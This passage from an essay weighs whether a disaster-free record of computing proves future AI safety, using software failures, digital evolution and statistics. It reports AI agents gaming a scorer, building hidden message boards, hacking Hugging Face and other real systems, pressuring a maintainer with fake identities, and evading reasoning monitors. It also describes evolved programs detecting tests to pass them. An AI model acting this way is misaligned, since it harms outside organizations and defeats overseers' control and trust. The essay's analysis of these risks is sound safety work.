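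In 45 minutes, Knight's software turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades, or about 1,500 a second. While looking for the cause, Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old routine on those servers too. The company lost over $460 million, and the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) reports that the losses nearly bankrupted it.

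All four systems kept doing harm by their own operation until something stopped them, so they count as contained runaways. Premise 2 is therefore false for software at the middle grade, as it is for nature. The Flash Crash is unusual among them because it came from many programs and traders reacting to one another rather than from a single program that escaped control. Other cases were costlier. A former White House official estimated that NotPetya, malware that Russian military hackers released in 2017, did about $10 billion of damage.

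People stopped the two slower runaways, removing the Morris worm over two days and halting Knight's orders after 45 minutes. Slammer ran out of vulnerable machines before anyone could respond, and it took an automatic pause to stop the runaway in the futures market. Moore and colleagues concluded that defenses against fast worms would also have to be automatic.

### Evolution inside a computer

Even before modern machine learning, some software did things that no one had written into it. Since around 1990, researchers have let programs copy themselves, mutate and compete. Early experiments usually started with a replicator that a person had written, but "Computational Life" later found that copying can begin with random code.

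Tierra, which the ecologist Thomas Ray described in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991), began with one program of 80 instructions that only copied itself. Ray's system introduced random errors and, when memory filled up, deleted old and faulty programs. Parasites soon evolved. They were about 45 instructions long and used neighboring programs' copying instructions because they had none of their own. Hosts that resisted parasites evolved next, followed by programs that used the parasites' processor time to copy themselves. Evolution also produced programs of just 22 instructions that could copy themselves unaided.

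Avida, which Chris Adami, Charles Ofria and Titus Brown began developing in 1993, gives each program its own memory and rewards certain logical calculations with extra processor time. *The Evolutionary Origin of Complex Features* (Lenski, Ofria, Pennock and Adami, 2003) reported that 23 of 50 populations evolved the hardest of these calculations, which checks whether two numbers have the same digits in binary. When only that calculation was rewarded, none of 50 populations evolved it. The polynomial experiments of Cicala and colleagues showed a similar need for intermediate steps.

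The programs stayed inside the machine because their designers had confined them. Tierra's programs consist of instructions for a processor that exists only as a simulation, so a program that reached another computer would be meaningless data unless that computer was also running Tierra. Avida is similar. Neither system gave its programs an instruction for opening a file or a network connection, and no mutation could produce one. The programs' good record is therefore evidence that this kind of confinement works, but not that evolved programs are harmless without it.

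Evolution can also use parts of the world that the designer didn't consider part of the system. Bird and Layzell (2002), in *The Evolved Radio*, evolved physical electronic circuits and rewarded them for oscillating steadily. One circuit scored well by picking up radio signals from nearby computers, using the tracks on its circuit board as an antenna.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), by Joel Lehman and many other researchers, collects first-hand accounts of such surprises. One account describes a harmless breach in a system for repairing faulty programs. The system scored each candidate by comparing its output with a file of correct answers. One evolved program deleted the file and produced no output, so the comparison found no errors.

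Ofria had a similar experience with Avida when he tried to stop mutations from speeding up copying. He tested each mutant separately and removed any that copied itself faster than its parent. Programs then evolved that didn't copy themselves when they received the test's distinctive inputs, and so passed as harmless. When he made the test's inputs look like the normal ones, programs evolved that used their faster method only some of the time, so some of them passed by chance. The programs evolved this way without any plan to deceive, because selection kept whatever survived the test.

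Lehman and colleagues collected these cases because they were surprising, so we can't use them to estimate how often such behavior occurs. But the cases do show that simple programs with feedback can defeat a safeguard without understanding it.

Evolution in these systems usually slows down after a productive start. *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics* (Bedau, Snyder and Packard, 1998) compared an artificial system called Echo with the fossil record of marine animals. Successful new adaptations kept accumulating in the fossil record, but not in Echo. One likely reason is that artificial worlds offer few ways to succeed. In Tierra, programs compete mostly by copying themselves using little processor time, so a program near the minimum length has little left to gain. In Avida, once programs can do every calculation the researchers reward, they gain nothing by evolving another.

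Living things also create opportunities for one another, as trees do for birds and birds do for parasites. Tierra's parasites are a small example, but short programs in a uniform memory have few ways to affect each other. Researchers disagree about which of these limits matters more. Both are limits of a small, closed world, so we can't assume that evolving software would also stop producing new adaptations on a network full of varied programs, data and people.

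### Why most programs have been safe

A great many programs have run without causing even a contained runaway. This has several good reasons behind it, but most depend on features a system would lack if it could plan and adapt.

One reason is that ordinary programs have fixed behavior. The last copy of Slammer ran the same 376 bytes as the first. Moore and colleagues found two mistakes in its random-number generator that kept each copy from ever trying a large share of internet addresses, and no copy could correct them. Fixed behavior also helps defenders, because what they learn from one copy applies to the rest. An adaptive system might correct its mistakes, and its copies might behave differently after different experiences.

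Most programs also accept only a narrow range of inputs. Slammer could infect only machines running particular Microsoft database software, and the Morris worm could infect only two families of computers. AI agents can interact with far more of the world because they read ordinary language and operate other programs. Narrow inputs limit where a program can act more than how much harm it can do there. Knight's servers lost $460 million while handling only stock orders.

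Ordinary programs have no model of the world, or only a very limited one, which can make them more dangerous. The selling program in the Flash Crash responded to trading volume but not to price, while a human trader would probably have noticed the price collapsing. The same limitation also makes these programs easier to stop, because a program with no representation of a trading pause can't plan a way around one. A system that plans has to predict the effects of its actions to some extent, so it might avoid crude errors like Knight's, but it could also anticipate attempts to stop it. Whether it would resist them depends on its goals, and we can learn little about that from ordinary programs, which have no goals.

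Dependence on maintainers is the protection most likely to carry over. Software needs people to supply electricity and replace broken hardware, and a planning system would too, unless machines could do this work. But this dependence helps only if people are willing to switch the system off. In 1988, many sites disconnected from the internet to escape the Morris worm, which also made it harder for them to get news of repairs. Moore and colleagues note that the Slammer worm was unusually easy to block because few important services used the same channel. If it had spread through ordinary web traffic, blocking it might have done more harm than the worm itself. Switching off a system that people relied on every day would do similar harm.

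Finally, people repair software after it fails. The Morris worm led to the creation of emergency response centers for computer security. After the Flash Crash, the SEC approved a trial of automatic pauses for individual stocks whose price moved 10% or more within five minutes. Repairs don't always reach everyone, as Slammer showed, and they may be too narrow. Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when it mistakenly used test data in live trading. It fixed that fault, but according to the SEC it didn't consider more broadly whether its systems could send other mistaken orders.

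Repair works best when the fault stays the same while people work on it. Ofria's programs adapted to his improved test, and a system that plans might adapt faster because it wouldn't have to wait for a lucky mutation. Repair also requires that people still be able to learn from the failure, and they might not be after an unrecoverable runaway.

### When engineers rely on past use

Engineers often have to decide whether a good record is enough to trust a component. An international standard for safety-related electronic systems, IEC 61508, allows them to count past use as evidence under a rule called "proven in use". The component must have a limited and clearly specified function, and its record must meet three main conditions:

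- The record must concern the same version of the component. Experience with an earlier version doesn't automatically count.
- The earlier conditions of use must be the same as the new ones or close enough. Engineers have to analyze any differences and show that they don't make the component unsafe.
- The users must have had a reliable way to detect and record failures. Otherwise, a lack of reported failures may only mean that nobody was looking.

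The record must also be long enough, which is a statistical question separate from these conditions.

Knight's failure illustrates the first and third conditions. The old routine may have worked well until 2003, but the 2005 change made it a different version. On the morning of the failure, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, and nobody acted on them. If a company ignores such messages, its records may show no failures even though its systems have detected them.

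The best-known example of the second condition is the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, on June 4, 1996, two years before the standard's first parts appeared. The rocket broke up and exploded about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to software in the inertial reference system, which measures a rocket's orientation and movement. Engineers had reused the software from Ariane 4 almost unchanged, and it had worked well there.

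Part of the software aligned the system before launch and kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off. On Ariane 4, this made it possible to restart the countdown quickly after a late interruption, a feature that launch teams had used once, in 1989. Ariane 5 didn't need the feature, but its engineers kept it, presumably because they thought it unwise to change software that worked. The failure then happened in five steps:

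1. Ariane 5 flew a different trajectory from Ariane 4, and its horizontal velocity built up five times as fast.
2. A number related to this velocity therefore became larger than it ever had on Ariane 4. The software tried to convert it to a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767, and the conversion failed.
3. The software shut down the backup unit's computer and, less than a tenth of a second later, the active unit's computer. Both units ran the same software and failed for the same reason.
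4. The active unit sent the main computer an error pattern, which the main computer treated as flight data. It swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.
5. The rocket turned too sharply, air pressure tore it apart, and its self-destruct system blew it up.

The engineers had found seven variables that could cause this kind of error and protected four. They thought the other three either had a physical limit or were far below the danger level, so they left them unprotected, partly to limit the computer's workload. They were right about the velocity-related value on Ariane 4, but nobody checked it against Ariane 5's trajectory, which the project's partners had agreed to leave out of the system's specification. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board concluded that a ground test with simulated flight data would have exposed the fault.

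The software had worked well on Ariane 4, but a hundred more successful flights would not have revealed the fault, because Ariane 4 could not reach the velocities that caused the Ariane 5 failure. The backup unit counted as part of the same trial, because it ran identical software in identical conditions. A million computers that run the same version of a program in the same way likewise amount to one trial.

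"Proven in use" is much stricter than premise 4. It lets an engineer rely on one component's record in nearly the same conditions, but the argument from past computation rests on the record of all software, most of which has little in common with the new system. An adaptive system would have trouble meeting even the first condition, since anything that changes its behavior arguably makes it a new version.

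The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board also rejected the project's view that software should be considered correct until it is shown to be faulty. It recommended assuming software is faulty until the best available methods show that it is correct. The board put the burden of proof on the people who wanted to launch the rocket, whereas the argument from past computation puts it on anyone who predicts a disaster.

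## The record of machine learning up to 2026

Fixed behavior and narrow inputs help keep most ordinary programs safe, but they offer less protection in systems that learn, so premise 2 needs a separate test for those systems. Nobody knows of a trained model that spread by its own operation before the end of 2024, but the incidents of 2026 make the safety record harder to defend.

### The record to 2024

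By late 2024, Hugging Face, a website for sharing machine learning models, hosted over a million of them, though many were modified versions of a much smaller number of originals.

Machine learning models often did things their developers didn't want. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato, Mikulik and colleagues, 2020) described systems that met their stated objective without achieving what the designer intended, and drew on a list of about 60 examples. In one, researchers wanted a simulated robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm learned to turn the red block upside down. In another, people watching through a camera rewarded a robot hand when it seemed to have grasped an object. The hand learned to hover between the object and the camera.

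Skeptics about AI risk could fairly infer from this record that training a model and running it under supervision seldom leads to a runaway, and that specification gaming, though common, does little harm when the system can act only inside a game or a laboratory. They couldn't infer that a model able to spread would not spread, because the models of the time lacked that ability. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, an outside group, whose testers later formed the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, checked whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023) reported that it was ineffective at this.

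### The break-in at Hugging Face

An AI agent is a language model that operates software and works through many steps of a task without a person directing each one. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's computers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's account. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what three outside researchers found during six days at OpenAI. METR took no payment, but OpenAI could remove confidential details. The researchers used AI agents to read most of the transcripts, and these agents were often unreliable, so the counts below are approximate.

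The agents were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym, in which each agent must break into a piece of software and return a hidden string as proof. OpenAI wanted to know what its models could do, so it ran the test without all the safeguards that it gives customers. It meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet. Most of the activity came from an unreleased internal model. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the three researchers, attributes roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol.

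Events unfolded as follows:

1. On July 8, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. One that couldn't solve its task left a message where others could find it. Over the next five days, about 1,200 agents used this unauthorized message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files.
2. Within hours, agents had worked out how to produce the correct strings without solving the tasks. From the published description of the test, they inferred that the scoring program would reject strings obtained this way, and hundreds of them looked for ways to fool it.
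3. On July 11, agents got into Hugging Face's systems. About 700 took part, mostly, according to METR, to learn how the scoring program worked. They ran code on dozens of servers and obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data.
4. On July 12, many of the agents' runs ended and the attack wound down. METR doesn't know why so many stopped at that point.
5. From July 13 to 19, agents attacked OpenAI's own research systems and gained full control of one group of computers. A security alert on July 19 led OpenAI to start shutting down the test, and a day later it connected the agents to the Hugging Face break-in.

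The scoring program in OpenAI's version of the test never made the check that the agents were trying to get around. Most of the agents already had the right string, so the break-in did not raise their scores. OpenAI compares this with a boat-racing game in which a program kept collecting the same targets and never finished the race. Unlike that program, which could act only within its game, these agents could reach other companies' computers.

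Many of the tasks were probably impossible. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks had not been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. Some agents read the board and refused to join the attack, writing that it was unethical.

OpenAI had earlier warnings. Agents in training had been leaving messages for one another since May 12, and an internal team noticed some of this activity in late May. When the agents' traffic caused an outage in early July, the staff who handled it didn't understand what the messages meant. They rebuilt the affected service, which erased the agents' message board. Agents had set up a new one by July 8.

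### Four incidents at Anthropic

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to search its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 runs, Claude broke into real systems belonging to three organizations. According to the test instructions, Claude was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic had also deliberately switched off the filters that block hacking in its public products.

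Four of the six runs involved Opus 4.7, which attacked a company with the same name as the fictional target. In its written reasoning, it recognized that the company was real but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. An internal research model broke into a different company's system, then stopped once it concluded that the system was real. A third model, Mythos 5, published a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python software. The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems before PyPI's security software removed it. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used credentials from it to get further into that company's systems.

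In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 had attacked real systems. Anthropic had missed it in its first search. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, many from work unrelated to hacking, and found no other case as severe.

Anthropic also revised its explanation in the September analysis. In July, it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, because Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. Anthropic now thought that Claude's reasoning was biased toward that conclusion and that the models had been reckless. When researchers restarted Mythos 5 partway through the incident with stronger signs that the internet was real, it usually kept going and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

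Anthropic also recreated the scenario in a simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. The company is unsure how well these rates predict behavior outside a simulation. In the real incidents, it found no sign that Claude had coordinated with other agents or pursued any goal beyond the task.

### The 122 runs

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a third set of tests. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, examines advanced models before their release. It ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models and deliberately gave the agents internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* confirms that the models' safeguards against hacking were intentionally off in these tests too.

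In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organizations. In the most serious, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project. It created fake identities and used them to press the maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on July 28, three days after the first of these actions, and stopped every run within an hour. The institute has found no resulting harm.

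The overall rate was 8%, but it varied widely between models. GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in one of its 35 runs. Mythos 5 must account for the other nine cases, in 43 runs, a rate of about 21%. The remaining five models did not overstep in any of their 44 combined runs.

Anthropic's July review found a far lower rate, about one run in 23,500. The two figures aren't comparable, because AISI's agents all had internet access and faced the same hard exercise, whereas Anthropic reviewed many kinds of test. In some of AISI's runs, a mistake in the instructions also implied that the exercise had no legitimate solution. The mistake can't be the whole explanation, since agents also overstepped in some runs where the exercise was described correctly.

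### Other cases and the limits of the count

There were earlier incidents. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that in December 2025, researchers working with ROME, an agent from the Chinese company Alibaba, noticed it attempting to mine cryptocurrency without authorization. According to Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, METR had documented 44 incidents at AI companies in which agents overreached, deceived their operators, or both. METR (2026) rates such incidents on overreach, which is how far an agent knowingly went beyond the user's intended limits, and deceptiveness, which is what it did to hide this. Neither scale measures harm, so a high score doesn't by itself indicate a runaway.

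An incident involving Google's technology followed in October. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* describes an experiment by Trajectory Labs, a research company, to see what agents would do with an impossible task. The company asked them to find the official answers to mathematics problems that didn't exist, and repeatedly told them never to stop. About 40 agents began probing the website of Epoch AI, which runs the mathematics test involved. When the researchers moved the experiment to a copy of the site, some agents found the real one and reconnected to it. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI couldn't confirm this independently.

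In September, OpenAI released six more incident reports under a new disclosure policy (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). On November 18, it described an agent that had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorized recipient but never ran them.

Nobody outside the companies knows how complete the public record is. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites an Axios report from late September that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, and The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* quotes his office's claim that the Hugging Face break-in was "one of at least 80 cyber incidents". No court has tested the claim, and OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem every major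 AI company has found.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organization, counted 11.3 publicly reported incidents a day in the 30 days to August 7, compared with an earlier peak of 10.5 a day in March. This count could rise simply because people are paying more attention. People may also blame AI for unrelated failures. When Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US aviation regulator had technical breakdowns in November, a cabinet secretary repeated a suggestion that superintelligent AI was responsible. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that investigators traced the failures to a router installation, a software bug and a shortage of network capacity.

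### Grading the incidents

| Incident | Conditions | Reported outcome | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | Isolation failed; customer safeguards absent; some tasks probably impossible | Access to dozens of servers; loss of credentials and some private data | Contained runaway |
| Claude in four Anthropic incidents | Internet open by mistake; hacking filters off | Unauthorized access to several organizations; malicious package on 15 systems | Breach |
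| AISI's 10 runs | Internet open by design; hacking filters off | No resulting harm found | Breach |
| Agents at Epoch AI | Impossible task; orders never to stop | Attempts to reach private records | Breach |
| OpenAI's email scripts | Agent had just lost its earlier context | Scripts never ran | Near miss |

The Anthropic and AISI cases are breaches only if unstated limits count. Anthropic's instructions didn't say which systems were off limits, and AISI hadn't told its agents to leave the public alone. But nobody had authorized the agents to attack strangers' computers, and both organizations treat the behavior as unacceptable.

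It is harder to say whether the Hugging Face break-in was a contained runaway. No model copied itself to another computer. OpenAI had started every agent and supplied the computing power, so the activity could last only as long as OpenAI's test did. Someone who thinks a runaway must reproduce would call this a very large breach rather than a runaway.

That requirement would also exclude Knight Capital's trading software, which never left Knight's own servers but kept sending orders until people stopped it. The activity at OpenAI continued for days without human direction and harmed another company. It also spread in one sense, because agents that found the message board learned methods from it and joined in. When OpenAI erased the first board, agents built another. By the definition applied to ordinary software, this was a contained runaway, though a mild one. AISI saw a smaller, harmless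 version of this, in which an agent left public instructions that later agents found and used.

The malicious package is the other borderline case. It reached 15 systems because they installed it automatically, but unlike a worm, it made no further copies of itself.

None of these events was an unrecoverable runaway. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described a far worse possibility in a September essay quoted by IBTimes UK. He wrote that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents might take over the whole internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He made this forecast while arguing for slower AI development. Even an event of that size would count as contained if people eventually regained control and repaired the damage.

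### Whether containment worked

On one reading, the record stopped being clean in 2026. Models from more than one developer attacked outsiders, and OpenAI temporarily lost control of some of its own computers. Stuart Russell, who in 2019 had reported the argument that machines will never kill millions because they never have, told a conference in November that "significant loss of control events" were already happening. He is right about events less severe than an unrecoverable loss of control.

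Defenders of the argument can answer that containment worked. Every incident ended, the known damage was modest, and the main incidents took place in tests of hacking ability, usually with safeguards switched off. In TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed*, a manager at the security company Forescout argues that the real weakness was in the surrounding infrastructure, and that controlled tests exposed it before criminals could exploit it widely.

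The companies' experiments partly support this answer. OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure in the ExploitGym test by a factor of more than 100. Its current monitoring system, which reads the agents' written reasoning, would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report concludes that the safeguards on its public products would have recognized the activity as unsafe. Anthropic found that the filters on one of its public models would have blocked its three main incidents.

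But these safeguards were absent, so the experiments show what would probably have happened with them. In the Hugging Face attack, the isolation that OpenAI did have failed. It subsided as the agents' runs ended, and OpenAI didn't discover its part in the attack until a week later. At AISI, a person spotted the malicious code, and the institute says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow.

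Monitoring also has weaknesses. One of Anthropic's new monitors missed the Mythos 5 incident when the company tested it on the transcript, because the monitor, like the model, accepted the claim that the model was in a simulation. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6.2 Astra, a later model, says that in some tests it is better than its predecessor at evading the monitoring of its reasoning, as quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Models can also recognize tests and adjust their behavior. OpenAI acknowledged in December that it wants assurance about far more situations than it can ever test, according to РБК-Україна's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ*.

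The incidents led to changes. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts, and AISI tightened its control of internet access. OpenAI paused some training in the summer and again in September. It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). In November, OpenAI agreed to give four outside organizations, including METR, long-term access to its models and staff (ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*).

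Containment therefore failed to keep agents within their limits, but nothing got permanently out of control. A skeptic can cite the absence of an unrecoverable runaway as evidence for premise 2 at the highest grade, though it was partly due to the agents' dependence on their developers' computers and partly to people who noticed in time.

### How little of the record is recent

METR measures how capable agents are by their time horizon. It gives a model tasks that take skilled people anywhere from seconds to many hours, and estimates the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) and its later updates give these values:

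| Model | Date | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Released March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Released February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | Released August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Released February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Evaluated March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

METR corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered its time-horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%. It considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that long. Even so, Mythos Preview's horizon is at least 270 times GPT-4's.

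A model's time horizon is a rough guide to whether it could have caused the incidents of 2026, because a long attack requires an agent to keep making progress over many steps. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents each lasted about 10 to 34 hours. A model that usually fails at a ten-minute task could hardly have done the same, however badly its developers had configured the test. However, a time horizon doesn't measure a model's tendency to break rules.

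People have been training neural networks since the 1950s, but models with a horizon of around 12 hours or more have existed only since early 2026, a little over 1% of that time. Defenders of the argument can fairly reply that experience shouldn't be measured in years, because developers now run agents on a scale that would have been impossible a decade ago. Anthropic's 481 million transcripts show how quickly experience can accumulate. But most of them record nothing like a day of unsupervised work with an open internet connection. AISI's test came closer to those conditions but had only 122 runs.

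The long quiet period before 2025 is therefore mostly evidence about systems that couldn't have carried out such attacks. Whether greater capability makes past and future systems incomparable is a question about premise 3. The recent record is also hard to apply to later models, because models keep changing. METR's tasks were already too short to measure Mythos Preview properly, and Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were both newer.

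## What a record without disaster can prove

Premise 4 is that something that has never happened in very many similar cases is very unlikely to happen in the next one. Statisticians can put a number on "very unlikely", but only after someone has defined a case and given a reason to think the cases are alike. Below, "disaster" means an unrecoverable runaway, the only severity grade still absent from the record after the incidents of 2026.

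### The rule of three

Suppose every trial has the same unknown chance p of disaster, and the trials are independent, so that the outcome of one doesn't affect the chances in another. The chance of getting through n trials without a disaster is then (1 − p)^n. If p is large, a long clean record would be a remarkable coincidence. We can find the value of p at which the chance of such a record falls to 5%:

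(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand brought this "rule of three" to doctors' attention in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives exact figures: it takes 29 clean trials to put the limit below 10%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%.

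*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) retells an example from the 1983 article. A contrast agent that radiologists have long used causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. None of the first 167 patients given a new agent reacts to it. The rule of three puts an upper limit of 3/167, or 1.8%, on the reaction rate, so the new agent could still be 12 times as dangerous as the old one. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) advises surgeons to remember the rule when they have not yet had a disastrous complication with a procedure.

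As *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains, the 95% means that if the true rate were above the limit, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%. It isn't the probability that the true rate is below the limit. To calculate that probability, we also need to say how likely we thought each rate was before we saw the record.

### Laplace's rule of succession

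In the 18th century, Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident we can be that the sun will rise tomorrow, given that it always has. He assumed that, before any evidence, every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After n clean trials, the probability that the next m will also be clean is

∫(1 − p)^(n+m) dp / ∫(1 − p)^n dp = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1),

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. For a single further trial this is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is Laplace's rule of succession.

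Suppose developers have trained 1,000 models without a disaster. Under the rule of three, the disaster rate could still be as high as 0.3% per model. At that rate, the probability of at least one disaster in the next 1,000 models would be 1 − 0.997^1,000, or about 95%. Laplace's formula gives a probability of 1,001/2,001, or about 50%, that none of the next 1,000 models will cause a disaster.

The answers differ because the 95% figure comes from treating the highest rate the record allows as if it were the true rate. Laplace's formula averages over all rates and gives more weight to those that fit the record better. After 1,000 clean models, the average rate is 1/1,002, about a third of the rule-of-three limit. If we knew the rate to be exactly 1/1,002, the chance of a disaster in the next 1,000 models would be 63%. Laplace's formula gives only 50% because the true rate may be far lower than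 the average, in which case the next 1,000 models would very probably be clean too.

The rule of three therefore gives a limit, and using it as an estimate can cause mistakes. One of Winkler's coauthors had a newborn daughter who was the first to test positive for a rare metabolic disorder, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule-of-three limit as the test's false-positive rate would have put her chance of having the disorder at about 2%. Winkler and colleagues instead used an average rate based on all the available information and got about 5%. The limit was a cautious figure for the false-positive rate, but it gave a less cautious figure for the chance that she had the disorder.

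### The role of prior beliefs

Laplace's starting assumption is also questionable. It gives a 50% probability to the claim that most models cause disasters, which nobody believed even before the first model. Winkler and colleagues show that the choice of starting assumption matters most when the event has never occurred. In the contrast agent example, they assume that the new agent is probably about as risky as the old one. With that assumption, the 95% limit from the 167 clean patients is 0.11% instead of 1.8%.

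Defenders of the argument from past computation can say that they never thought disaster likely, but how much a clean record should raise their confidence depends on which disaster rates they thought possible. Suppose they begin 50% confident that disaster is impossible for systems of this kind, and spread the other 50% evenly over all possible rates. After 1,000 models without a disaster, they should be 99.9% confident that it is impossible. If the only other possibility they considered was a rate of one in 10,000, the same record would raise their confidence only from 50% to 52.5%, because 1,000 models without a disaster would be unsurprising at that rate.

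In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) makes the same calculation for tests in which people try to get harmful output from an AI model. If a dangerous model would produce harm on 1% of prompts and an acceptable one on 0.5%, a clean result on 520 prompts shifts the odds toward "acceptable" by a factor of about 14. If both rates are a thousand times lower, the odds shift by about 0.3%. Kaur objects to dismissing clean results altogether, because for common harms they can be stronger evidence than a single observed failure. The clean record of past computation likewise counts heavily against the view that disasters are common, but few people who worry about AI hold that view of past systems.

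### What counts as a trial

Premise 1 supplies the enormous numbers that make premise 4 look irresistible. The limit for a new AI system depends on which of those numbers we use:

| Trial | Clean trials | 95% limit per trial | Limit for one training run of 10^25 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation in the observable universe | 10^120 | 3 × 10^-120 | 3 × 10^-95 |
| Operation in an animal nervous system | 10^41 | 3 × 10^-41 | 3 × 10^-16 |
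| Trained model of any kind | 10^6 | 3 × 10^-6 | 3 × 10^-6 |
| Model that can do about 12 hours' work | 20 (assumed) | 14% | 14% |

The same disaster-free past seems to justify near certainty of safety or almost no confidence, depending on the row. The tiny limits come from adding the operations of stars and worms to those of AI systems, as if each operation had the same chance of starting a disaster. Counting in small units makes no difference by itself. A thousand training runs of 10^25 operations each total 10^28 operations, which gives a limit of 3 × 10^-28 per operation. Multiplying by the 10^25 operations in the next run gives 0.3%, the same as counting whole runs.

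Operations don't all have the same chance p of causing a disaster, because a disaster depends on how they fit together. The multiplications in a chess program are no different from those in an AI that plans a cyberattack. The operations within one process also aren't independent, since each one starts from the results of earlier ones. A spreadsheet that adds up the same column a billion times has had one opportunity to go wrong on that column, so we can't multiply (1 − p) by itself a billion times.

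Whole models can be dependent on one another too. Suppose the million models on Hugging Face were all modified versions of 100 originals, and that versions of the same original were either all dangerous or all safe. There would be only 100 independent trials, and the limit would rise from three in a million to about three in a hundred.

Test results raise the same problem. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined results of zero or nearly zero published by AI companies. One from OpenAI came from repeated attempts at a single task, and one from Anthropic counted tasks that the model could attempt 30 times. Neither number can be treated as a number of independent trials. Kaur adds that a model might recognize when people are testing it and follow one policy throughout, in which case a thousand tests without a failure would be evidence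 mainly about that policy.

### Exchangeability and trends

Both rules also assume that trials are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti showed in the 1930s that an endless series of exchangeable trials behaves as if every trial had the same unknown chance of the event. This lets us use past trials to estimate p for a future one.

The assumption that models are exchangeable implies that if we learned one of 1,000 models had caused a disaster, but not which one, we should think each equally likely to have caused it. Hardly anyone would accept this if the models ranged from a 1990s program for reading handwritten digits to an agent that can work alone for 12 hours.

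A long record without disaster can prove almost nothing if the risk is rising. If the expected number of disasters doubles with each new model, the total for the first n models is h₁(2^n − 1), where h₁ is the expected number for the first model. The expected number for the next model alone is h₁ × 2^n, which is almost the same. Whether the record covers ten models or a thousand, if it is clean, it puts a 95% upper limit of about 3 on the past total. The limit for the next model is therefore also about 3, which corresponds to a 95% chance of disaster.

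Slower growth in h weakens a record less. If h rises by 10% with each model, even an endless clean record is consistent with a 26% chance of disaster from the next model. A record of ten clean models would give the same figure if h were constant.

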